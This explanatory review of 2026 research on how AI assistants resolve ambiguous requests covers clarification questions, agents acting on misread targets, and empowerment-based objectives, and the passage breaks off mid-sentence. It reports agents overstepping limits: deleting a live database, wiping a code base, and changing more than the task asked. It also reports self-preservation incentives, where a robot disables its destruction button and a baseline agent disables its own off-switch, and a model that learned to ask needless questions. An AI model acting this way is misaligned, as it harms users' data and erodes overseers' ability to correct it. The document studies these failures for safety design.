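The workshop robot never hears from the colleague whose bench it takes apart, but someone using a language-model assistant can tell it that it has misunderstood. An explicit correction should outweigh any earlier guess. Even so, an assistant can accept the correction and still produce work shaped by its first reading.

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to help polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes that the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for a meeting of engineers about why a software release failed. The assistant adds the causes and fixes, but the memo still plays down the failure, as a memo for a board might. The researchers call this *early posterior collapse*. The assistant acts as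 if it had settled on one reading before the user resolved the ambiguity, and the clarification doesn't fully correct it.

### A correction that leaves traces

The main dataset has 290 short dialogues about writing, planning and coding. Each starts with a request that has several plausible readings, and a later message makes clear which one the user meant. A language model judges whether the final answer meets the clarified request and scores its *contamination*, meaning any wording, content or structure left over from the rejected reading.

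Lin and colleagues gave two models the same information in different orders. The table shows how often the final answer succeeded.

| Model | Full request | Clarification first | Ambiguous request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

Both models did worst when the ambiguous request came first. The paper gives no margins of error, and with about 290 tasks in each condition, the 7-point gap between the last two columns for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance. The other model's gap of nearly 10 points makes chance a less likely explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied about 74% of the user's explicit constraints in every order, so it evidently read the clarification.

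When the ambiguous request came first, the models succeeded in 69% of writing tasks but 24% of coding tasks, and contamination was about twice as high in coding. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early guess about a program's interface or data format gets built into all the code that follows, whereas a writer can often fix one sentence without changing the rest. The coding tasks may also have been harder. But in another test, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of coding dialogues and revised their work in 86.4%.

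The "posterior" in the name describes behaviour. If the posterior had literally collapsed, the intended reading would have had probability zero and no clarification could have raised it, but the models revised their answers about nine times in ten. Nobody measured the probabilities the models gave to each reading. An assistant that thought both readings equally likely and started writing for one of them would have behaved the same way. The experiment is therefore evidence that the models committed to one reading, but it doesn't show whether overconfidence was the cause.

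Assistants often condense long conversations into summaries, which can make the problem worse. In the Meta tests, 62.5% of summaries erased the ambiguity. Only 5% adopted the wrong reading, but an assistant working from a summary that erased the ambiguity would have had no sign that the point was ever in doubt. Summaries raised the success rate from 43.2% to 48.7% but also raised average contamination from 0.18 to 0.23.

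Asking the model to keep a list of possible readings was much worse, with average contamination of 1.03. A list differs from a posterior because nothing makes the model lower the weight of a reading when the user rejects it. The helper that averaged over goals did well because it revised its weights every few steps.

In a small supplementary test, success rose from 17.5% to 27.5% and measured contamination fell to zero when the model was told to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. These success rates would fit 7 and 11 successes in 40 dialogues, a difference that could easily be chance. In another small test, the model committed to a wrong reading 40% of the time when it answered directly, and never when it asked first. Asking alone still left some contamination, which disappeared when the model also rebuilt its answer from the clarified request.

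Gemini 2.5 was no longer current when the paper appeared in September 2026, but the researchers chose it because its public versions were stable. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so one of the tested models graded its own responses. Lin and colleagues also say they can't rule out ordinary order effects, such as a bias towards recent text or sensitivity to where an instruction appears. A bias towards recent text should have helped when the clarification came last, but a model might give extra weight to an opening message for reasons unrelated to guessing goals.

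### What a question is worth

An assistant that asks before it starts has less to undo, but questions take up the user's time, and many make no difference to the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes REVOIR, a method by which the assistant asks only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking.

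REVOIR starts with a belief about what the user intends. In principle, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each message:

$$b_t(\theta) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta)\,\pi^{\text{user}}(a_t \mid s_{t-1}, \theta)$$

Here $b_t(\theta)$ is the probability of intent $\theta$ after turn $t$, and $\pi^{\text{user}}$ is the likelihood that a user with that intent would have said $a_t$ in situation $s_{t-1}$. Nobody can list every intent people might express in words, so a language model proposes a few. In the question-answering experiment, it proposes five, scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and divides each score by the total to get probabilities.

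In that experiment, the model rescores the whole conversation at every turn, so probabilities don't grow by multiplication as they did in the workshop. If the other four intents each score at least 1, the favourite's probability can't exceed 10/14, or 71%. But a score of zero removes an intent from consideration until the model scores it again.

REVOIR then compares the value of acting now with the value of asking first. If the action is final, the value of acting is, in simplified form,

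$$V^{\text{act}}(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,G(a,\theta) - C(a)\Big]$$

where $G(a,\theta)$ measures how well action $a$ serves intent $\theta$, and $C(a)$ is its cost to the user. To value a question, the assistant imagines a user with each intent, simulates that user's answer, updates its belief to $b'$, and estimates how well it could then act:

$$V^{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[V^{\text{act}}(b')\big] - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{answer})$$

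The assistant checks whether the value of asking, $V^{\text{ask}}$, is larger than the value of acting, $V^{\text{act}}$. It can't search every possible question and action, so in practice it samples a few candidate questions and one or more candidate actions.

This differs from asking until confidence passes a threshold, because a question is useless if every possible answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the assistant is. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, a version that asked until its beliefs were concentrated enough used about twice as many questions as REVOIR did on its tightest budget (3.9 against 1.9), and its answers were slightly worse (0.52 against 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1).

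The comparison changes if the user can correct the action afterwards. Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed more than once. If the assistant names the actor from the 1947 film, the user can reply that they meant the remake. Acting now has revealed what they wanted, much as a question would have. Writing $R(b)$ for the immediate value of the best action, the value of acting becomes

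$$V^{\text{act}}(b) = R(b) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{correction}}\big[R(b') - C(\text{correction})\big]$$

where the second term is zero if the user accepts the first answer. With Llama 3.1 8B and the most generous budget for questions, REVOIR asked an average of 5.6 questions when its answer was final. When the user could correct it, it asked 2.6 and received 1.3 corrections, with answers of about the same quality.

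In a second experiment, the assistant plans cooking tasks in a simulated home for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences. A policy that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR needed no training, but it used examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied 50% to 52%, about as many as an assistant that always asked, and it asked one eleventh as many questions. The users were simulated, and the underlying model, Llama 3.1 70B, was old.

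Ordinary assistants didn't ask more clarifying questions when they reasoned more. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and it asked very few questions above the "low" setting. They found similar trends in the other reasoning models they tried. The extra effort seems to have gone into writing a better answer to the model's own interpretation of the user's question.

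One of those models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, often covered several readings instead of choosing one. When asked about Santa, it listed actors from several versions of the film. Direct answers of this kind scored higher than every method in which the model asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. Hedging like this works well when covering every reading adds only a few lines for the user to read.

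### When certainty makes questions worthless

Hedging is harder when the request is to delete something. Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete "the old project folder", and two folders, A and B, fit the description. As in the pottery bowl example, deleting the right folder gains 1 and deleting the wrong one loses 50. Asking the user which folder they mean subtracts 0.1 and settles the matter, so asking first yields a net gain of 0.9.

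If the assistant gives A a probability of $p$, it values deleting A at $p - 50(1-p)$, which again beats leaving both folders alone once $p$ passes about 98%. From then on, the expected gain from an answer, before its cost, is

$$1 - \big[p - 50(1-p)\big] = 51(1-p)$$

The last column of the table shows what an answer is really worth if the assistant's guesses are right only 90% of the time.

| Assistant's probability for A | Value of acting now, by its own estimate | Gain from an answer, by its own estimate | Does it ask? | True gain from an answer |
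|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 (leaves both) | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.51 | Yes | 5.1 |
| 99.9% | 0.949 | 0.051 | No | 5.1 |
| 99.99% | 0.9949 | 0.0051 | No | 5.1 |

In the last row, the assistant undervalues the answer by a factor of a thousand. It deletes the folder, at an expected loss of 4.1, instead of asking the question, at a loss of 0.1.

A better question wouldn't help, because the limit applies to all of them. If $L$ is the most that the user could lose when the assistant acts on its favourite reading and another one is true, then before costs,

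$$0 \le \text{expected gain from any question} \le (1-p)\,L$$

The lower limit follows from a standard result, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues restate, that a Bayesian never expects an answer to make its decision worse if the same actions are available before and after. The upper limit holds because an answer can improve the outcome only when the assistant's favourite reading is wrong, which the assistant thinks has probability $1-p$. As $p$ approaches one, every question looks worthless to the assistant, because it predicts the user's answer from the same belief that is in doubt and so expects the user to agree.

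An overconfident assistant also expects few corrections. In the question-answering experiment, REVOIR sets the chance of a correction to one minus the probability of the most likely intent. Underestimating that chance does little harm when the question is about a film, because the user can still object. But if the assistant has permanently deleted the wrong folder, an objection can't restore it.

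One way round this is a rule that ignores the probabilities. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an assistant act when some action is acceptable under every admissible reading of what the user wants, ask when each reading is feasible but they share no acceptable action, and suggest the smallest permitted change to the constraints when the request is impossible. Under this rule, the assistant asks about the folders even when it is 99.99% sure of one reading, because neither deletion suits both. The rule has the same weakness as the worst-case score for the factory key, because it depends on which readings are listed. If the list includes far-fetched readings, the assistant will ask constantly, and if it leaves out folder B, the assistant won't ask at all.

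Another approach, used in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), is to have the agent report its confidence in an action separately from its uncertainty about the user's request. An agent shopping online, for example, can be confident that clicking on a blue shirt is a sensible next step even though the user never mentioned a colour. If its uncertainty about the request passes a threshold, the agent has to ask for clarification, however confident it is in the action.

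Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which deliberately left out information. Each method was measured by its F1 score, which combines the share of an agent's questions that were needed with the share of needed questions that it asked. On the household tasks, having the model report two separate numbers raised the average F1 score by 73% over a method that reported one confidence value, and by 36% over one that also remembered its earlier values. The two-number method scored best with every model on the shopping tasks and with four of the five on the household tasks. Both numbers still come from the model's own report, so an agent that hasn't noticed a second possible reading will report that the request is clear. Matsnev lists overconfidence as a main limitation of such methods.

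### Asking about the wrong thing

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) tested whether assistants ask for missing information. They took ordinary exam-style questions and removed details that the answer depends on, such as the age and medical history of a patient with chest pain. A simulated user supplied a detail only if the assistant asked for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 obtained all the missing details before answering in only about 12% of cases. Gemini still got 57% of the answers right, so it was often right without having all the details.

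Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model of seven billion parameters, rewarding questions that targeted missing details and penalising early answers. The share of cases in which it obtained all the details rose from 21% to 68%, and its share of correct answers rose from 33% to 62%. But it also learned to ask when nothing was missing. On a separate set of tasks, it answered only 62.5% of the clear ones directly, compared with all of them before this training. These figures are consistent with a set of just eight clear tasks, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The model probably asked unnecessary questions because all the training questions had something wrong with them, which gave it little chance to learn when not to ask.

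Unneeded questions can also make users read the useful ones less carefully. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. Many of those actions were probably fine, but people who nearly always say yes may stop reading what they are approving. REVOIR penalizes a question for the number of words in it and its answer, but not for making the user read the next question less carefully.

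*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) studies users who leave out goals because they have mistaken beliefs about the assistant. In one example, a user asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees. The tests used planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, in which each model was shown the stated goals and the plan the user had in mind, and had to work out the full set of goals.

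None of the models asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence about their normal behaviour, because the prompt told them to name the goals in a single reply. When the researchers had them ask questions, the results were mixed. With one pair of prompts, the answers helped Gemma identify the complete set of goals in 42% of block-stacking puzzles, up from 13%. But Qwen's success on puzzles about planetary rovers fell from 52% to 37%. After asking, both models more often added goals that the user didn't have. The "user" was another language model, which sometimes gave wrong or misleading answers. All the tested models were fairly small, so larger ones may do better.

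Recent agents have similar trouble with web tasks. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks, such as hiring a freelancer or finding a recipe. Simulated users of different ages and levels of expertise put the tasks in their own words. On average, the agents met 69% of a task's requirements when given the original instruction and 44% when a simulated user made the request.

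The agents could ask up to five questions per task, but asked only 609 in 3,330 runs. Just 24% of those questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't raise its score on the users' requests, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%. Showing it the user's profile didn't recover the loss either.

Guessing wrong about unstated wishes explains only part of that loss. In 17% of the cases where an agent did worse than with the original instruction, it lost only requirements the user had never mentioned. In 60%, the user had told the agent the requirement, and the agent acted on it but still got it wrong. This resembles what Lin and colleagues found, though the agent may simply have had trouble keeping track of the request through a long series of actions. In another 11%, the agent stopped because the user had asked to see a draft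 or review the work first. The automatic check counted this as failure, although the agent had done what the user wanted.

Missing goals and missing rules also have very different effects. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 computer tasks, each in a complete version and in versions where the goal, the context or the rules were vague or missing. Each model ran with four different programs for managing its tools, for 20,160 runs in total.

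| What was vague or missing | Tasks completed, compared with full instructions | Rules followed, compared with full instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Down 57 points | Most runs still complied |
| The rules on what the agent may do | Down 2 points | Down 73 points |

When the goal was unclear, many agents didn't finish, some because they had stopped to ask a question that nobody answered. When the rules were unclear, agents finished almost as often as before but broke rules along the way. Part of the 73 points is unavoidable, since an agent can't be expected to follow a rule that nobody has told it. But Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions the agents did ask would mostly help with unfinished work and leave most of the violations in place. A missing goal is easier to notice than a missing rule because it stops the work. Missing rules are more worrying for bystanders,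 because the rules that protect them are often ones the user didn't think to mention.

### The wrong target on a live system

When an assistant misreads a request in conversation, the user gets a bad answer, which they can ignore. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent with access to tools can act on the same misreading and permanently change something before the user sees it, and that later steps then build on the change.

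Ji and colleagues measured how coding agents behave in that position. They wrote 69 routine maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and based each on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. For each task, they varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread irreversibly through a shared system. This produced 2,208 instructions. The agents ran in isolated test environments, with requests for confirmation turned off.

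In 56% to 68% of the runs where an agent acted, depending on the agent and model, it changed something the user hadn't meant or went further than the task required. Vague descriptions of the target, such as "the old one", were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing.

Raising the stakes barely made the agents less likely to act. It should have, according to the reasoning behind REVOIR, because a larger possible loss $L$ makes an answer more valuable. An agent might have reason to act anyway if it were nearly certain of its target, but the targets were often ambiguous by design. The agents seem either to have been badly overconfident or not to have weighed the loss at all.

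Sometimes an agent can avoid both asking and guessing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives the example of the request "clean up my Gmail", which might mean archiving messages, deleting them or unsubscribing from mailing lists. It proposes that the agent should ask the user or present the options, and that silently picking one reading counts as a failure. If the user is slow to reply, archiving first would be a reasonable hedge, because they can still delete the messages later. The folder example has no similarly reversible action unless the system keeps deleted files for a while.

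Agents in real use have also destroyed things that people needed. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which an agent from the software company Replit wiped a company's code base during a test run, and Replit's chief executive apologised. The cause is easier to examine in another case, in which an agent deleted PocketOS's live database, because the agent's written account is public. Ji and colleagues write that the agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, and that the loss disrupted car-rental businesses, though it was later reversed.

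In its own account, the agent blames an unchecked guess about what the command would do. Ji and colleagues blame the instruction more, because it left the agent free to act outside the staging environment. On either account, the agent could have been perfectly calibrated about what the user wanted and still run the command, so a wrong inference about the user's goal was probably not the main cause.

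The calculation from the folder example also applies here, except that the uncertainty is about what the command will do rather than what the user wants. The agent can check which database a command will delete without interrupting anybody. This takes little effort and could have saved the live database, but an agent that is already sure of the answer, or never considers that it might be wrong, has no reason to check. Asking the user whether to delete the test data might not have helped, because they could have truthfully said yes and the agent would have deleted the live database with their approval.

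## Protecting options without inferring a goal

If an agent's restraint depends on its beliefs about people's goals, false certainty can remove that restraint. The agent could instead protect many possible goals at once, with weights that people's behaviour can't change. The workshop robot would then leave bench B standing because somebody might want to work there, even after watching a thousand steps towards A.

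### What the agent could still do itself

Two early methods of this kind protect the agent's own abilities. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation* for cases where the designer may have written the wrong reward. The designer adds a set of auxiliary reward functions. For each of them, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent could expect to collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The agent's actual reward becomes

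$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An action that greatly changes what the agent could achieve, such as wedging a crate into a corner, costs it reward. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could avoid being switched off and pay nothing for it.

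The auxiliary rewards can be random. In tests on small grids, as few as five random reward functions were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to reach one goal correlates with the ability to reach many others. Their basic version failed one test by disabling its own off-switch. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the method.

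Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead reward the agent for remaining able to do whatever somebody might ask of it next:

$$r_{\text{future}}(s) = w\,D(s) \sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from state $s$. Since $\gamma$ is below one, tasks that take longer count for less, and impossible tasks count for nothing. The weight $w$ sets how much future tasks matter, and $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. Each future task is to reach a particular state of the world, and all states are equally likely to be chosen, so an agent that breaks a vase loses credit for every task that requires the vase to be intact.

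This reward has an odd side effect. If somebody is eating lunch, the agent will soon be unable to do any task involving the food, so it has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by comparing the agent's state $s$ with the state $s'$ that would have resulted from a default such as doing nothing. When actions have certain results, $V_i(s)$ becomes $\min(V_i(s), V_i(s'))$. The agent then gets no credit for saving the lunch, which would have gone anyway. (The loss-only rule of Alamdari and colleagues has the same form, but compares with the starting state.)

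Both methods can miss harm to a bystander whose abilities differ from the agent's. If an agent walks off with the only key to a factory, nobody else can get in. But the agent can still open the factory, and could put the key back if a later task required it, so its own abilities have hardly suffered.

### Counting what a person can still do

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, have the agent look after the person's abilities instead, using a measure called *empowerment*. It is the largest possible *mutual information* between the person's next $T$ actions and the state that follows, or roughly how far their choice of actions can determine the outcome:

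$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_T)} I(A_1,\dots,A_T;\, S_T \mid s)$$

When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. If the colleague can choose only between two benches, she has 1 bit of empowerment, and removing one bench reduces it to zero. Her empowerment would also be zero if a lottery chose her bench regardless of what she did.

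In the paper's illustration, a robot controls four doors. A robot that infers goals opens door B for a person who wanted door C. A robot that increases the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves door A shut because the person can't fit through it, and door D shut because it leads to the same place as C.

Du and colleagues then compared the two approaches on a grid where a simulated person is trapped by blocks that only the assistant can move. They ran 100 trials for each starting position, placing the person's goal at random. The step counts below cover only trials in which the person reached the goal.

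| Assistant | From a corner | From the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, neither right | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every space a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Raises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited. This gave the assistant no new evidence, so the mistake lasted until the trial ended at 1,000 steps.

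Empowerment worked better than inference when the list of goals was wrong or very long. With a short list that included the right goal, inference was just as reliable and, from the centre, nearly twice as fast. Placing the goals at random also suits an assistant that treats all spaces alike. Real people's goals are less evenly spread, and an assistant that ignores goals can't take advantage of that.

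### Counting the goals a person can reach

Plain empowerment ignores what people want and the mistakes they make. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a score that accounts for both without the robot forming beliefs about anyone's actual goal. A *possible goal* is a set of states in which a person would count as having got what they wanted. The robot has a list of possible goals for each person and a model of how the person would behave if they had each one.

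For each goal $g$, the robot calculates the person's capability $C_g(s)$, which is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is

$$C_g(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and it is zero if the world has reached an end without the goal being met. In effect, it is the probability that the person will reach the goal, with a discount for delay. The person's individual power, in bits, is then

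$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

A person who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has a power of 1 bit. The exponent $\zeta$ is above one so that reliable options count for more, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With $\zeta = 2$, a person who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has a power of zero.

Heitzig and Potham derive these formulas from a list of requirements. One requirement is neutrality, which means the score depends on how well the person can reach goals, not which goals those are. Her footsteps therefore can't lower the weight of bench B.

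The score also gives the robot a reason to ask for confirmation whether or not it is sure of the person's goal. Suppose a person can order either of two irreversible actions but gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the person's capability for each action by 1%. If the robot obeys at once, that capability is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation, the capability rises to 0.96, but a second confirmation would lower it slightly because of the added delay. An assistant that asks only when it expects to learn something would skip the question once it was sure of the user's intention. This robot would still ask because people sometimes give the wrong order, although it would ask too little if it underestimated how often they do.

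The robot also has some less welcome incentives. In a simple model with two buttons, it usually leaves its pause button working but disables the one that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. This choice depends on how useful the robot thinks it is. If it overestimates its usefulness, disabling the button also removes one way of correcting that mistake.

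The 2026 proposal is purely theoretical. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version on a small grid, where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The robot treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The grid had only one person, so the test couldn't show what happens when helping one person harms another.

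### One bench among a hundred options

Counting all goals alike gives trivial ones as much weight as vital ones. Suppose the colleague can do 100 different things in the workshop, all with certainty. Without bench B she can do 99, and her power falls by only 0.0145 bits. If the robot turns the bench's timber into two stools, and each lets her do something new, she has 101 options and more power than before. The robot would therefore take the bench apart to make the stools, although hearing her footsteps would not lead it to do so.

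The proposal does protect some vital things, because the robot also considers people's future power. If it threw away a diabetic's insulin, the person would lose nearly all their later options. But the proposal can miss things that matter a great deal to one person and aren't needed for anything else, such as the half-built bowl in the pottery studio. After the robot grinds it up, the potter can still use the clay to make another bowl. By this score she has lost little more than time, because the score leaves out how much she wanted that particular bowl.

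Weighting the goals equally also wastes good evidence. If the colleague has sat down at bench A and started work, the robot still treats her as equally likely to want bench B. This may matter little when the robot is only keeping a bench available, but it matters more when the robot could be helping, as in the grid experiment, where equal weights led to slower help.

### One person's power at another's expense

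An assistant can also increase a user's options by reducing a bystander's. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies this in a set of small grids. A later version tests 400 randomly generated layouts in which an assistant moves boxes while a user and a bystander each try to reach a goal, and both can succeed.

One kind of assistant raised the user's empowerment, and the other helped the user reach their goal. The table shows how often each left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have left them with.

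| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two assistants was statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues call the second method goal inference, but their appendix indicates that this assistant is told the user's goal. It therefore harmed the bystander by giving no weight to anyone but the user, not by mistaking what the user wanted.

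The 96% figure is for an assistant that can hold the bystander still for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that freezing the bystander helps because the bystander's movements interfere with the user's progress. They think the assistant that raises empowerment freezes the bystander less because its calculations already assume that the bystander moves at random.

Some of the harm came from inaction. In some layouts, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed that corner. This counted as disempowerment because the baseline was an assistant that acted randomly, which would sometimes free the bystander by accident. Disempowerment rates would probably have been lower if the baseline had been an assistant that did nothing.

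(Designers can use the same kind of measure to check for such harm. *In Search of a Lost Metric* (2025) uses it to assess how a robot moving through a crowd affects people's ability to move.)

The obvious remedy is for the assistant to count the bystander's empowerment too. In a separate test by Yang and colleagues on 110 layouts, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. When it maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward.

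A plain sum also lets the assistant take from someone with little power if it can give more to someone who already has plenty. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that resists this:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

$I_h$ is the power of person $h$, and $\xi$ sets how strongly the score favours people with the least power. With $\xi = 1$, each person contributes one divided by their effective number of options, and the robot tries to keep the total low. Suppose two people have two options each, so the total is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes one option from the first person, that person alone contributes 1, so the total stays above 1 however many options the second person gains.

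That protection weakens as more people stand to gain. Three people with two options each contribute 1.5 in total. If the robot takes an option from one of them and gives the other two five options each, the total falls to 1.4, which counts as an improvement. With ten other people, giving each of them a third option is enough to outweigh the one person's loss.

Heitzig and Potham prove that if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$, no gain to $k$ others, starting from two options each, can make up for one person's loss of their last remaining choice. A designer who wants to protect one bystander against a group of ten therefore needs a $\xi$ of about 3.5 or more. The guarantee covers only that last choice, so it wouldn't protect a colleague who can do 99 other things from losing bench B.

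The robot also takes people's future power into account, with penalties for inequality over time and for uncertainty. It then favours actions with a high long-term score but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, because the score may leave out something important about power. Somebody must set a parameter for each of these steps, and their choice can determine who loses an option.

### Where the prior went

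An agent that counts all goals equally still has a prior. In the future-task reward, this prior is explicitly a uniform distribution over all states. Dividing the sum in Heitzig and Potham's score by the number of goals would turn it into an average over equally probable goals and change one person's power only by a constant.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a version of empowerment based on how people actually behave. Its main proof shows that, under certain conditions, raising this empowerment also raises a guaranteed minimum for the reward people get on average. The conditions include that people's possible rewards are spread uniformly and that people behave as the Boltzmann model predicts. The average is taken over all possible rewards, so the minimum doesn't guarantee anything for a particular person with an unusual goal.

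Unlike a posterior, these weights don't change as the agent watches. This prevents the workshop robot's mistake of becoming nearly certain from weak evidence. But if the designer gets the weights wrong, no amount of evidence will correct them.

A designer can easily list the possible goals badly. Suppose the list has nine things that someone might make at bench A but only one goal for bench B, "work at B". Taking B apart then removes one goal in ten, a loss of 0.15 bits. If the designer had listed nine things for each bench, the loss would have been 1 bit, even though the benches and the colleague are the same.

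Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that a list of goals can distort the result, because some goals appear in many more variations than others or are much broader, and that somebody could exploit this. To avoid the problem, they treat every possible state of the world as a goal instead of using a separate list.

This remedy moves the choice into the model of the world. If the model distinguishes nine arrangements of tools on bench A but represents bench B as a single object, B again gets about a tenth of the weight. The remedy is also simplest when no state can be reached by two different routes. Otherwise the "goals" become possible paths into the future, so a state with many routes to it counts for more than a state with one.

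In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham considered using single end states as goals but decided against it, partly because the resulting set wouldn't behave well when someone refined the world model. The 2026 paper says that both the choice of goals and the model's level of detail could go wrong. So the remedy stops a designer from favouring bench A by writing a longer list, but a more detailed map of bench A would still favour it in much the same way.

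A time horizon can also act as a prior. Yang and colleagues calculate empowerment over three steps, so an exit four steps away isn't counted. Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment also depends too much on how the designer encodes people's actions.

The robot also still relies on a model of human behaviour, and errors in that model can do harm. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would limit a menu to about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ choices, because people with a low rationality coefficient $\beta$ pick the wrong item too often from a long menu. With $\zeta = 2$, that is about six choices for a $\beta$ of 2 and 19 for a $\beta$ of 3. A robot that underestimated $\beta$ would take away options people could have used, and would score this as empowering them.

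Inference can even return under another name. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes the next stretch of a program for as long as a language model finds the text predictable enough, and leaves the rest to the programmer. The aim is to spare people routine typing while they keep the important decisions. The paper describes this as help without inferring a goal. But to judge that a piece of code is predictable is to guess what the programmer would have written. If the language model is overconfident, the assistant will write straight past a decision that the programmer wanted to make. (In an editor, they can at least delete it.)

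### Inference for helping, a fixed limit on harm

Since goal inference is better at helping and fixed weights are harder to mislead, a designer might want to combine them. Du and colleagues point out that this would have easily fixed the failures of goal inference on their grid. When a person is stuck beside a block that covers their goal, an assistant that switched to raising empowerment would move the block.

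Their second experiment came close to a mixture. Twenty people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could see the craft but not the flags, so it had to infer the player's aim from their last 20 inputs. People landed successfully 17% of the time with a copilot trained only on the game's results, and 33% when the copilot's training also rewarded a rough approximation of empowerment.

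When the copilot gave empowerment too much weight, it overrode the player and hovered, so the craft never landed. People usually have to give up some options to achieve anything, so an agent that values options too highly will get in their way.

Heitzig and Potham suggest two other mixtures. In one, the robot starts with equal weights on all possible goals and updates them by Bayes' rule as it watches, at a speed the designer chooses. This would make the robot more helpful, but it would also allow it to become falsely certain again. If the colleague's only options are the two benches, taking B apart counts as a loss of 1 bit at equal weights. After 25 misleading steps and ordinary updating, bench B has a weight of 1 in 1,025, and taking it apart counts as a loss of 0.0014 bits. Slower updating only delays this, as tempering does, unless the designer also sets a minimum weight for each goal.

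The other mixture keeps the two calculations apart. The robot infers what its user wants and helps with that, but only through actions that keep people's long-term power from falling, on average, below its present level. Writing $L$ for long-term power, with the parameter for inequality over time set to 1, an action is allowed if

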